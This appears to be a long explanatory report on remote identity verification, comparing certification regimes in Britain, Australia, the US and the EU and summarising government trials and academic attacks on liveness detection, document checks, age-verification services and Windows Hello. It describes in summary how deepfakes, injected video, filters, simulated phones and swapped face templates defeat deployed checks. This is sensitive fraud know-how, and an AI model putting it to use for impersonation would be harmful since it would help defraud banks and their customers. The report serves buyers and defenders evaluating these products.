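The Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA), the government body in charge of the scheme, explains how certification works in *What are valid certificates under the UK digital identity and attributes trust* (2025). OfDIA approves the certification bodies, and the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits them. The certification body alone decides whether a service passes. OfDIA then checks that each certificate follows the scheme's rules and sends back any with missing or incorrect information.

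A certificate is invalid if the certification body broke the scheme's rules, even if the service met every requirement. A certification body can start work while it is still applying to UKAS for accreditation. Its certificates are valid in the meantime, but they lapse if UKAS rejects the application, and its clients can't join the public register until UKAS approves it.

A buyer should check the register first. Under the Act, the government must register a provider that has a valid certificate and meets the other conditions, with limited exceptions. Public authorities may share information with registered providers to help them check people's details, which gives providers a practical reason to join. Since 2026 there has also been a trust mark, which the Act allows only registered providers to use. Ruth could look for the mark in an app, but the register is better evidence because a fraudster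 can copy a logo.

Many services are built on another company's service. Suppose Ruth's bank buys from a reseller whose app passes selfies to another company's certified face check. If the face-check company loses its certificate, the reseller loses its own too, because that certificate depended on the face check being sound. One supplier's missed renewal could therefore remove several services from the register at once, even though their security hasn't changed. The bank needs to know whose certificate its supplier depends on.

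A certificate must give its expiry date, the type of service and the identity profiles the service can produce. These profiles come from government guidance that scores an identity check on things like the strength of the evidence and the match between the person and the evidence. OfDIA's list of required contents doesn't include a software version or the share of fakes that got through. The bank would still have to ask for the laboratory report to find those.

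### Accreditation in Australia

Australia's Digital ID Act 2024 also created a voluntary accreditation scheme, but under this one the Digital ID Regulator, a role held by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, decides which companies to accredit. Identity providers can apply, as can services that confirm particular facts about a person and exchanges that pass the data between companies. A provider must be accredited to work within the government's own Digital ID system.

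An applicant must submit assessments of its security, fraud controls and effect on privacy, and the results of a penetration test. If it verifies faces online, the rules also require tests of the face matching and of PAD, using ISO/IEC 30107-3. The assessors must be independent of the people who designed and run the system. Accredited companies go through a review every year.

The regulator can suspend or revoke an accreditation and seek civil penalties in court, including against companies that falsely claim to be accredited. As in Britain, the applicant arranges and pays for most of the evidence. But an official body reads that evidence before deciding, whereas in Britain OfDIA checks whether the certificate is in order and leaves the judgement to the certification body.

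An Australian bank is free to use an unaccredited supplier. If it does, the accreditation rules on testing don't apply to that check.

### The United States

The main American document is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, whose fourth revision, SP 800-63-4, came out in 2025. It requires PAD for remote checks, with a 7% limit on successful fakes, and the PAD must be tested under ISO/IEC 30107-3. It also requires periodic independent tests of the biometric algorithms. The previous revision, from 2017, recommended but did not require PAD for biometric logins.

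To counter injection attacks, NIST requires controls that make it more likely that the images come from a real camera, and analysis of the images for signs of forgery. It sets no error limit comparable to the 7% for PAD. A provider could therefore satisfy the wording with a virtual-camera detector that misses many attacks, unless the assessor asks how well it works. The EU's requirement for a High-level laboratory test is considerably more demanding.

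The guidelines bind federal agencies. In a 2019 memorandum, the White House told agencies to follow them, including later versions. Each agency decides which assurance level its service needs, and it can depart from the standard controls if it records why and what it is doing instead. A company that sells to an agency has to meet the requirements in its contract. For everyone else, including Ruth's bank, the guidelines are voluntary.

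NIST doesn't certify products or penalise anyone for falling short. Companies that want outside confirmation usually turn to Kantara, which accredits assessors and awards a trust mark based on their reports. Companies have a full assessment every three years and a lighter review in the years between. Kantara can withdraw the mark if a company no longer meets the criteria.

A buyer should check which revision of NIST's guidelines a Kantara listing is based on, and whether the approval covers a full service or only a component. Criteria for the fourth revision appeared only in July 2026, so an older approval may rest on weaker requirements. A component might do the document check and selfie well but leave the customer to confirm the address or handle suspected fraud. If nobody does the missing parts, the whole check doesn't reach IAL2, the middle of NIST's three levels, even though an approved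 company did most of it.

No general US federal law requires a private company to have its identity check independently tested, but some rules for particular uses do. For example, doctors who prescribe controlled drugs electronically may use a fingerprint or another biometric to approve a prescription. The Drug Enforcement Administration requires tests by NIST or an approved laboratory to show that the matching software accepts no more than one stranger in 1,000. These tests measure how often the software mistakes one person for another, not how well it resists fakes.

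### What do banks have to do?

Laws against money laundering require banks to identify their customers, but generally include few rules about the technology they use to do it. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body behind most of these laws, published guidance on digital identity in 2020. It asks banks to understand how much assurance a system provides and decide whether that is enough for the risk. It prefers systems tested against recognised standards, but doesn't require a particular test.

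American rules are the loosest. A bank must have a written programme that lets it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. It may use documents, other sources such as credit records, or both. The bank must also have its anti-money-laundering programme independently tested, but its own staff can do this if they are independent of the work they test. The testers would normally check whether the bank followed its procedures, but they wouldn't normally try to fool the identity system, for example by holding a mask up to the camera.

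The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires many lenders and other financial companies that aren't banks to run a penetration test every year unless they monitor their systems continuously. The rule is meant to protect customers' data, so a company could comply fully and still have a liveness detector that accepts a photograph.

Britain's money laundering regulations accept an electronic identity check if it is secure from fraud and misuse and gives appropriate assurance that the person is who they claim to be. They leave a bank to decide how to prove that its check meets this standard. A certificate under the trust framework would help the bank make its case to a regulator, but the regulations don't require one.

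European rules are more specific about the technology. Under European Banking Authority guidelines in force since October 2023, banks should assess a remote onboarding product before they introduce it, including its exposure to impersonation fraud, and keep monitoring it afterwards. If no employee takes part in the check, the bank should use liveness detection and a reliable face-matching algorithm. But the bank can do the assessment itself. A small bank lacks the masks and the video-injection skills to test the product, so it will probably rely on the vendor's certificates.

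The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial companies to test the systems behind their critical functions every year, using testers who are independent but may be employees. Supervisors also select some larger institutions that must undergo a red-team exercise on live systems at least every three years. If the exercise covers a supplier's systems, the institution must make sure the supplier takes part.

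A bank covered by DORA therefore has a legal reason to write its vendor's consent to testing into the contract. The testers may still skip the identity check, because they choose targets according to the threats facing the bank and may find the payment system more attractive.

From July 2027, a new EU anti-money-laundering regulation will let banks verify customers with identity documents, or with electronic IDs and qualified trust services that meet eIDAS requirements. ETSI revised its specification to take account of both this regulation and eIDAS, according to Biometric Update's *ETSI defines EUDI Wallet ecosystem’s trust infrastructure with standards rollout*. Laboratory tests would be compulsory for the checks used by banks that take the eIDAS route, but would remain optional for banks that continue to photograph documents and faces themselves, unless a supervisor asked for them.

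### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who needs an assessment | Against what | By whom | How often | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU qualified trust services | Every qualified provider | eIDAS, with ETSI TS 119 461 binding from August 2027 | Accredited assessor and laboratories | Every 2 years | Loss of qualified status, fines |
| EU wallets | Every wallet provider | National certification scheme | Accredited certification body | Yearly, with a vulnerability assessment every 2 years | Suspension, then cancellation |
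| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, which exclude one-to-one verification | Article 15 and related duties, from December 2027 | The provider or a notified body | Before sale and after substantial changes | Fines, removal from the market |
| UK trust framework | Providers that want recognition | Trust framework | Approved certification body | By the certificate's expiry date | Loss of certificate and registration |
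| Australian Digital ID Act | Providers that want accreditation | Accreditation rules | Independent assessors, then the regulator | Yearly review | Suspension, revocation, penalties |
| US federal guidelines | Agencies' services; others by choice or contract | NIST SP 800-63-4 | Kantara's assessors, if the provider chooses | Every 3 years, with yearly reviews | Loss of Kantara's mark |
| Bank identity rules | The bank's own controls | Money-laundering law; DORA in the EU | Often the bank's own independent staff | Yearly tests under DORA; varies elsewhere | Action by the bank's supervisor |

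## How did products on the market perform in government trials?

Ruth's bank can learn from a certificate that a product passed a test, but rarely how the product compares with its rivals. The US government's 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) allowed such a comparison by putting face matchers, document checks and liveness detectors from competing vendors through common tests. Most of the face matchers did well, but most of the document checks and liveness detectors accepted more fakes than the organisers considered tolerable.

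### How the rally worked

The Science and Technology Directorate of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) organised the rally with the Transportation Security Administration and NIST, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. The tests took place at the Maryland Test Facility in Upper Marlboro. DHS selected the participants from the vendors that applied, according to Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta*. DHS published the results under aliases, so a vendor's name is public only if it chose to reveal it.

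Each phase tested one part of the identity check.

| Phase | Systems | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to a document | 16 | 1,632 volunteers |
| Checking documents | 7 | Genuine and forged identity documents |
| Liveness detection | 18 | 645 volunteers, plus photos, screens and masks |

Volunteers in the first phase used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The liveness phase used the same three models.

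The genuine documents came from Maryland and California. Homeland Security Investigations, a law-enforcement agency within DHS, supplied forgeries through its laboratory, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Access to these forgeries is a big advantage over a private laboratory, which may not be allowed to possess forged documents.

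For each measure, DHS set a threshold at which it would consider a system effective, and a stricter goal. For example, an active liveness system met the convenience threshold if it refused no more than 5% of genuine people. DHS doesn't certify or endorse products that met a threshold.

### Matching a selfie to a licence

Ten of the 16 face matchers met every threshold and five met every goal, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three systems refused more than half of genuine users. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the test facility, suggested that high refusal rates might come from wrong settings or trouble processing the images. A bank would notice such a fault within hours, so it is less dangerous than one that lets impostors in unnoticed.

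By contrast, Paravision's system refused fewer than 0.08% of genuine users. It made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people, or about one in 300,000.

But a thief with several stolen licences would pick one whose owner looked a bit like him. For pairs of people with similar demographic characteristics, the median system's false match rate was 11 times as high as for random pairs. Only seven systems had acceptable rates on this measure, so the headline count of ten that "met every threshold" apparently excludes it.

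The same omission explains two claims that seem to conflict. Shufti is one of the five vendors that met every goal, yet Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* says that only Paravision did. Only Paravision met the goal of fewer than one false match in 10,000 comparisons of demographically similar people. Shufti had 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000.

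Biometric Update's headline calls these comparisons "targeted" spoof attacks, which makes them sound like a harder test than they were. Sharing a demographic group is a weak resemblance. The twins in NIST's earlier study were a much harder test, and a mask or deepfake of Ruth would be too.

### Forged licences

The document results were much worse. Five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries to meet the trial's threshold, and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one system met both thresholds. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives exact figures for the two vendors that named themselves.

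| System | Forgeries accepted | Genuine documents refused |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink (alias 6) | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Alias 3 | Just under 5.7% | Missed the threshold |
| Incode (alias 5) | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| Alias 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |

Alias 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents but more than 10% of forgeries, so a forgery was over three times as likely to get through as a real licence. It may have been set up badly for these two states, but a high rejection rate still doesn't show that a system is good at detecting forgeries.

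Incode can truthfully advertise that it met two of the three goals, since its system rarely refused genuine licences and rarely suffered a system error. But it missed the third, the one that matters for fraud, by accepting about one forgery in seven when NIST's guidelines allow one in ten. Incode may have chosen a lenient setting, so one pair of error rates can't show whether Microblink has better technology or just a different threshold.

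Two states are also a narrow sample. DHS found in an earlier trial that accuracy depended on which state issued the document, so a system that does well on Maryland licences could do badly on Ruth's.

### Photos, screens and masks

DHS sorted the liveness attacks into three classes. Paravision (2026) describes Class A as printouts and screen replays, Class B as masks or cut-out photos, and Class C as attacks that need special hardware or more money. Twelve of the systems were passive, meaning they analysed pictures the testers had already taken. The other six were active, and the testers ran their whole capture process with people in front of the phone.

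Only one of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for APCER, the share of attacks accepted. Among the six active systems, two met it and one more met the goal, as Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported. The three strongest entries whose vendors are known were:

| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine people refused | Average time |
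|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io (active, A2) | 0% | 6% | 18 seconds |
| Paravision (passive, P9) | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia (active, A5) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |

The times aren't quite comparable because the passive figure excludes the time taken to capture the picture. Another active system, A6, came last among the active entries on every measure. The second-best passive system accepted nearly 14% of attacks, about eight times as many as Paravision's.

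All three vendors in the table presented their results as a success. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said that its system had met all the thresholds, which Identy.io's had not. Paravision said that its system was more secure than the best active system, but it was comparing itself with Idemia's system, not the one that accepted no attacks. Identy.io's system led on security and speed but refused too many genuine people. Which system is best for a bank depends on whether accepting attacks or refusing genuine people costs it more.

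Eight of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for wrongly refusing genuine people, but only one met the threshold for stopping attacks. Vendors may have tuned their detectors to avoid annoying customers, or the detectors may be weak. Either way, a bank that runs a short trial with its own staff would see that the product refuses few honest people but could easily miss how many masks it accepts.

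Three of the six active systems stopped enough attacks to pass, compared with one of the 12 passive ones. With so few systems, that gap might be luck. If the two kinds were equally good and four systems passed, at least three of the four would be active about one time in 12. Paravision's chief product officer argued that the results had overturned the view of passive liveness as the weaker option, but they show only that a passive product can be very good.

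#### Cheap attacks can beat a detector that stops expensive ones

The American vendor Aware entered one active system and one passive system. The active system stopped every Class A and Class B attack. The passive system stopped every Class C attack but still missed the APCER threshold, so the fakes that got past it must have come from the two cheaper classes, A and B.

So a product that stops attacks at one level may not stop those at the levels below. A detector that recognises the surface of an expensive mask may not be good at spotting a screen. Ruth's bank should therefore ask for results at every level, including the lowest. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) also reports that several of Identy.io's competitors were vulnerable to Class A attacks, which a fraudster could prepare at home.

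The phone mattered too. Identy.io refused 3.4% of genuine people on Android, and the 6% in the table is its rate on iPhones.

### A dark room and no one to help

The volunteers in most trials have decent light and a phone that works well, but Ruth might open her account on the sofa at eleven at night. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured how such conditions affect genuine users. Their team included DHS biometrics staff and scientists from SAIC, the contractor that ran the tests.

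In September 2024, the researchers photographed 634 volunteers with the same three phone models used in the rally and gave the images to nine commercial passive detectors. Customers were already using eight of them. The vendors had set their detectors to refuse about 1% of genuine people. The researchers checked whether each detector's refusal rate stayed under 3% on the phone where that rate was highest.

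| Conditions | Detectors under 3% on every phone |
|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 |
| Good light, app takes the picture by itself | 4 of 9 |
| Very dim light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 |

One detector did not refuse anyone in office light, whichever phone they used. In dim light, it refused 66% of people using the iPhone, 38% using the Pixel and 4% using the Samsung. A laboratory that tested it only in office light, or only on the Samsung, would have missed the high refusal rates.

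Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of the conditions from differences between vendors and phones. For a typical detector that refuses 1.4% of genuine people in office light, the model predicts 2.8% when the app takes the picture and 5.4% in dim light.

The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether darkness directly helps a fraudster. The researchers worry that it could help indirectly. Nearly all users are honest, so a bank that gets complaints about refusals will be tempted to loosen the detector. The looser setting would then apply to everyone, including an attacker who has set up ideal lighting for a mask.

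### What happens when a bank combines two checks?

The rally tested document checks and face checks separately, but a bank uses both. The measured rates allow a rough calculation of how the two would perform together. Suppose Ruth's bank buys Incode's document check and Paravision's liveness detector, and requires applicants to pass both.

If the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply. An honest person gets past the document check 99.4% of the time and the liveness check 99.5% of the time:

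0.994 × 0.995 = 0.989

So the bank would refuse about 110 honest people in 10,000. A fraudster with a forged licence and a mask has to fool both checks:

0.1379 × 0.017 = 0.0023

A fraudster who faked both the licence and his face would succeed in 23 of 10,000 attempts, but he would have a better chance if he faked only one. He could put his own photo on a forged licence and show the camera his real face, which the liveness detector would usually accept. His chance of passing both checks would then be 0.1379 × 0.995, or 1,372 in 10,000. Or he could steal a genuine licence and wear a mask of its owner, in which case he would only have to fool the liveness detector.

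Here are the same calculations for four combinations, per 10,000 attempts of each kind.

| Document check and liveness detector | Honest people refused | Forged licence and mask | Forged licence, own face | Stolen licence and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink and Paravision | 363 | 1.5 | 88 | 165 |
| Microblink and Idemia | 780 | 2.9 | 84 | 320 |
| Incode and Paravision | 110 | 23 | 1,372 | 169 |
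| Incode and Idemia | 537 | 46 | 1,313 | 328 |

In every row, a forged licence combined with a mask succeeds far less often than the attack a criminal would choose. That attack is a stolen licence with a mask against Microblink's document check, and a forged licence without a mask against Incode's. A better liveness detector, whatever its certifications, would do almost nothing to stop the forged licence.

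These figures are illustrations, and no one tested the combinations. They leave out the face matcher, which might reject a poor mask, and the check against outside records, which might catch invented details. The phases also used different attacks. The table omits Identy.io's detector because its measured rate of zero would make both mask columns zero, and no finite test can establish that the true rate is zero.

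The weakest assumption is that the two checks fail independently. If half of all fraudsters are skilled and only they ever succeed, they must succeed at twice the average rate on each check, which is 27.58% of the time for Incode and 3.4% for Paravision. They would get a forged licence and a mask past both checks 0.94% of the time. Across all fraudsters that is 47 in 10,000, double the original answer. Honest people would be refused less often than independence implies if, for example, the same bad camera spoils both pictures, because the two checks would then refuse many of the same people.

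### Earlier trials and the next one

The rally followed a similar programme, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* summarises its results. The demonstration tested 12 document checks on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake identity cards, but DHS never released the detailed results. DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST built that figure into its guidelines. Paravision's account of the rally wrongly says that no one had assessed document checks before.

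The demonstration tested six active and 15 passive liveness systems with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. The median system accepted 2% of attacks that used screens or printed photos, but one system accepted 88%. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack.

The median active system accepted only 85% of honest people. Error rates were 20% for people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% for younger adults. Paravision reports that DHS again found higher error rates among older users for some active systems in the 2025 rally.

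Four of 21 systems stopped every attack in the demonstration, but only one of 18 did in the rally. The attacks and the participants had changed, so the drop doesn't mean products got worse.

In its own 2023 evaluation, NIST tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on stored photos and videos (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). NIST had kept the images secret, but the types of attack were public, so developers could have prepared for them. Several developers' algorithms performed well against printed photos, replayed screens and flexible silicone masks. Other attacks produced high error rates in every algorithm. The silicone result is a little surprising because ENISA rated advanced silicone masks the most successful kind of fake.

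Ngan concluded in Identity Week's *Two NIST studies evaluate face recognition software* that no algorithm detected all nine types of attack, although combining algorithms improved the results. The algorithms were three-year-old prototypes that used no special cameras or interaction with the user, so the study is better evidence of how uneven detectors can be than of how well the products a bank could buy today perform.

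None of the published liveness results covers injected video. The third phase of the rally dealt with people impersonating others using high-resolution photographs, displays, masks and other techniques, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*. In September 2026 DHS announced that it would extend the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, as Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. The new round should help to show whether the document checks that struggled with ordinary forgeries can handle AI-generated ones. It may still test only the deepfakes themselves, and not the route by which they enter the system.

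### Do certified products do better?

The rally's aliases prevent readers from matching its results to the vendors' certificates and checking whether certified detectors stopped more attacks. Only four vendors, responsible for five of the 18 liveness entries, have said which results are theirs. At least three of the four also have laboratory results for liveness detection.

| Vendor | Laboratory result | Attacks in the rally |
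|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | 0% APCER at iBeta Levels 1 and 2 | 0% accepted |
| Paravision | 0% APCER at iBeta Level 2 | 1.7% accepted |
| Aware | FIDO face verification certificate | Passive system missed the threshold |

The evidence is thin and doesn't show that the laboratories made mistakes. The attacks that beat Paravision's system may have been in Class C, which iBeta's Level 2 test roughly leaves out. Even if a system stops all 150 attempts with one species of attack, that species' true success rate could still be 1.7%. Aware's case is potentially more serious, because the attacks that beat its passive system came from the cheaper classes, which the FIDO test is supposed to cover. But Aware may have certified its active system or another version, and the FIDO rules allow some attacks to succeed.

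Identy.io reports that iBeta measured a BPCER of 0%, but the company's system refused 6% of genuine users on iPhones in the rally. A full iBeta Level 2 test includes 250 genuine attempts, so a 6% refusal rate would produce about 15 refusals, and luck is unlikely to explain zero. The rally's larger and more varied group of volunteers is a better explanation, although a change of software version could also account for the difference.

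Good results in a government trial don't always carry over either. Idemia's detector caught every attack in the earlier demonstration, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, but its system in the rally accepted 3.3% of attacks. Again, the product, the attacks or both may have changed. A vendor could also enter a version prepared specially for the trial, and a bank couldn't tell from the published results whether the app on Ruth's phone runs the same one.

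Vendors are kept anonymous because they volunteer for these trials, and some would stay away if a bad result appeared under their name. But this means that customers of the vendor behind document alias 4 may still be using its product, and they can't identify it from the results.

A bank can sometimes draw a conclusion even when a vendor won't disclose its alias. Only two liveness entries met every threshold, and Paravision and Idemia have said those entries were theirs. Any other vendor that admits to taking part in the liveness test must therefore have missed at least one threshold. The same reasoning works for document checks, where only Microblink met the thresholds for both kinds of error. It doesn't work for face matching, because ten systems met every threshold, and the vendor of one of the five that met every goal has never identified itself.

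## What have outside researchers found in deployed products?

The published results of the US government trials don't include injected video, but university researchers have tried it on commercial products. Outside researchers can test a product without the vendor's invitation and publish without its approval. They usually work without source code or inside knowledge, as most criminals would. Their targets have included face checks for airlines and insurers, age checks on adult websites and the face login on office laptops.

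### Deepfakes made from a single photo

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, tested the face liveness services that six large Chinese technology companies rent to other companies' apps. The researchers paid for access like any customer and gave the vendors code names. They assumed the attacker had one photo of the victim. They used six deepfake programs to turn such photos into fake selfies and videos, which they sent directly to the services. They counted a fake as successful only if it passed the liveness check, matched the victim's face and got past the deepfake detector, if the service had one.

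| What the user has to do | Services tested | Best results for the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Upload a selfie | 5 | Over 95% accepted at two services |
| Look at the camera for a short video | 5 | Over 40% at every service, over 90% at one |
| Read out some digits | 4 | Over 60% at one service |
| Turn the head, blink or open the mouth | 2 | 80% at one service |

These rates come from the most effective programs. Some of the others never got a video through.

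Asking users to say digits aloud added little protection. One company advertised that its service compared the speaker's lip movements with the digits, but the service accepted a video in which the lips didn't move. Another company's service did make the comparison, and it rejected every fake until the researchers matched the lip movements to the digits.

Only two of the six companies had a deepfake detector. One of these detectors stopped every fake video from one program, but it passed about 60% of the fakes from another and only 37% of genuine videos.

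Sending a file straight to the service skips any protection in the customer's app, so these rates may overstate the danger to real accounts. Li and colleagues also attacked the apps of four customers: an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city's citizen card. They used volunteers' accounts and replaced the camera's picture with a deepfake. The attack worked on all four apps, each of which had at least 15 million users or downloads.

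The researchers then tried vendors outside China. A German vendor had passed tests against Level A and B attacks under ISO/IEC 30107-3, yet its basic check accepted 84% of the deepfakes, and 82% got through when it also asked users to move. PAD tests don't cover injected video, so this doesn't mean that the laboratory made a mistake. Li and colleagues found that fakes shown to a camera hardly ever worked on the cloud services they had tested.

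The vendors confirmed the findings, and one announced that it was working on deepfake detection. The percentages are now out of date. Vendors can now have their products tested against CEN/TS 18099, which didn't exist in 2022, and the attacks have changed. According to Firc and colleagues, setting up a convincing synthetic face now takes minutes, and detectors that catch deepfakes made with older programs do poorly on those made with new ones. Buyers therefore can't use the 84% figure to judge the German vendor's current product.

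### Age checks on adult websites

Injected video still got past many commercial face checks in 2026. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) studied 15 companies that check visitors' ages for adult websites in Britain, France, Germany and Italy. They had no inside access and completed the checks honestly before trying to cheat them.

Ten of the companies estimate age from a face. The researchers tried six kinds of false content on each: photos, 3D face models, social-media filters, live deepfakes, video-game characters and recorded videos. They delivered each kind by three routes and allowed up to three tries for each of the 18 combinations.

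| Route | Systems that accepted at least one fake |
|---|---|
| A screen held up to a real phone's camera | 5 of 10 |
| A phone simulated on a computer | 9 of 10 |
| A real phone with altered software | 7 of 10 |

All ten systems accepted at least one of the 18 combinations, but the number varied widely. Three accepted all 18, a fourth accepted 14, and the other six accepted between one and six. A website could therefore gain a lot by choosing the right supplier, but the published results don't show which company is which. The researchers offer unredacted data to people who can show they want it for research or auditing, so a website's auditor may be able to find out.

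Filters got past nine systems, while deepfakes and recorded videos each got past eight. Any teenager can use a filter, but the researchers tested only their own adult faces, so the result doesn't show whether a filter can make a 15-year-old pass for 18. The recorded videos are a more direct threat, because a teenager could submit a video of any adult.

The five systems that accepted a screen are harder to excuse than those that accepted only injected video, because videos on a screen are among the cheapest fakes in a PAD test. Yoti, one of the 15 companies, already had iBeta letters for its liveness detector. Its system may have been among those that rejected every screen, but the results are anonymous, so no one can check.

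#### Fake licences

Eight of the companies accept identity documents. The researchers chose obvious fakes, such as a driving licence from public material online. Four companies accepted them, and all four asked for only the front of the document and no selfie. The four that refused the fakes also asked for the back, a selfie or both. This suggests the extra requirements help, but the researchers used a different fake licence when they needed both sides, which may also have affected the results.

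One company's face check was the only one to resist both the filters and the simulated phone, but the same company accepted a fake licence. On a website that offered both of its methods, a visitor who couldn't trick their way past the face check could use a fake licence instead.

The researchers bypassed every method they tested except credit-card checks. But they tried only an invented card number, which is a weak test because a teenager would be more likely to borrow a parent's card.

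#### How the companies replied

The researchers contacted 37 companies and websites before publication. Twelve acknowledged the report and said they were fixing the problems or planned to, and two providers and one website discussed improvements in detail. The other 25 had not acknowledged it when the study came out.

A provider could fairly object that the law mainly aims to stop children from stumbling on pornography, not to defeat a determined attacker, and Lavermicocca and colleagues accept that this may be a regulator's goal. They argue that the checks should still be robust because adults have to show their face or an identity document in a very sensitive setting. If a simple trick defeats the check, those adults have taken a privacy risk for little benefit. The researchers also criticise regulators' lists of acceptable methods, because two products that use the same method can differ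 enormously in how well they work.

### Faults between the supplier and the app

An attacker can also defeat a face check without fooling the camera. *Living a Lie* (2024), a study from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, examined 18 face recognition libraries, packages of ready-made code that developers build into mobile apps. Over half had security problems, mostly related to liveness detection. An attacker could exploit these flaws to forge an identity without a deepfake and with few resources.

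The researchers looked at how each library chooses the movements it asks for and how the result gets back to the app. This matters because the attacker owns the phone. If the phone chooses the movements, the attacker can pick ones he already has on video. If the phone reports the result, he may be able to report a pass without doing the check. This resembles the fault imagined earlier in the server of Ruth's bank.

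To see how far the problems had spread, the researchers scanned 18,096 apps and found 802 that used libraries they recognised. Those apps had over 100 million downloads in total. About 40% of the apps, or roughly 320, were affected. That figure probably counts apps containing a weak library, and some of their developers may have added their own protections. Still, one supplier's mistake can evidently reach dozens of apps built by other developers.

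Customers also make mistakes. Lavermicocca and colleagues found that 16 of the 100 most visited adult websites sent the video to the visitor's device before the age check and relied on the device to blur it. They could remove the blur on eight. They also tested 154 sites with a VPN, a service that makes a visitor appear to be in another country. One site blocked the VPN and two checked ages wherever the visitor seemed to be. On the rest, visitors could usually avoid the check by appearing to come from a country that didn't require one, so even a perfect face check wouldn't have stopped them.

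### Logging in with someone else's face

Windows Hello for Business lets employees log in to a company's network with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. It recognises people who have already enrolled, unlike Ruth's bank check. Biometric Update reported that Tillmann Osswald and Baptiste David of the German security firm ERNW demonstrated a weakness in the system at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. Germany's BSI funded most of the work as part of a long-term project to analyse Windows.

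Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), published on the researchers' company blog, explains the weakness. When an employee logs in with a password, the computer can use the password to produce a secret key. In this system, a face can't be used that way, so the computer has to store everything it needs to unlock its database of faces. Someone with administrator rights on that computer can therefore open and change the database. In their first demonstration, the researchers swapped the identities attached to two enrolled faces, which let the administrator and a colleague open each other's accounts with their own faces.

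On stage, one researcher enrolled his face on a separate laptop, copied the resulting template to the other researcher's machine and logged in as him, according to TechSpot. The face matcher worked correctly, since the man in front of the camera matched the stored template.

Microsoft replied that the attacker must already have administrator access, and that an additional protection called Enhanced Sign-in Security defends against the attack. Both points are fair, and the researchers had made them too. An intruder with administrator rights can already do a lot of damage to one computer, but the attack also lets the intruder log in to the company's network as somebody else.

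Some computers can't use the protection described in the second point, according to Petri's *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business Could Allow Unauthorized Device Access*. The researchers didn't expect Microsoft to fix the underlying problem, because similar issues had gone unresolved before. A real fix would have to derive the key from the face itself, which they think would require a massive redesign. Storing the templates in the computer's security chip wouldn't help much, since the computer would still have to retrieve them without a secret from the user.

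Blackwing's earlier study of fingerprint readers similarly found that the laptops were not running all the protection Microsoft had designed.

### The European age-verification app

The European Commission's age-verification app is a free template for national governments, not a commercial product. A user proves their age to the app once, and the app then confirms to websites that they are old enough. On 15 April 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called the app "technically ready". The next day Paul Moore, a British security consultant, showed he could bypass its protections in under two minutes. SOFX's *EU Declared Age App “Ready” While GitHub Flagged it Unfit* (2026) reports that the public page hosting the code carried a warning against real-world use.

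According to heise online's *EU age verification app*, Moore found that the app protected its PIN poorly and let users reset the limit on wrong guesses and turn off the biometric check. Someone holding the phone could therefore use its owner's proof of age. Baptiste Robert, a French hacker, confirmed the findings. Biometric Update's *New version of EU age verification app to follow biometrics bypass* also reported claims that the app could expose personal data stored on the phone, including biometrics.

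The Commission first said the hackers had tested an outdated demo, which the hackers denied. It later said that even the "final version" online was still a demo. That is a good defence against the charge that it had put people at risk, since nobody could download the app yet, but it doesn't fit well with the announcement that the app was ready. RTÉ's *EU updates age-check app after vulnerabilities found* reported that the Commission also said it had published the code so that developers could test it, and that it was preparing a new version. In that sense the process worked, because outsiders found the faults before the public had the app.

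In late April 2026, the European Commission said the age verification app was ready for deployment and urged member states to make it available by the end of the year (*Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app*, 2026).

TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* (2026) describes how Moore got around a newer version in July. He used Anthropic's Claude to build two browser extensions in minutes. One imitated the app but left out the document check. The other forwarded a website's request to a phone elsewhere, which returned a genuine proof of age.

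Moore says that both attacks would still work if the Commission turned on every other protection. That is easy to believe for the forwarding attack, because the proof is genuine. The app is supposed to confirm an age without revealing whose it is, so the website has no obvious way to notice that the proof belongs to someone else. His claim is less certain for the imitation app, because a protection that recognises the genuine app might stop it.

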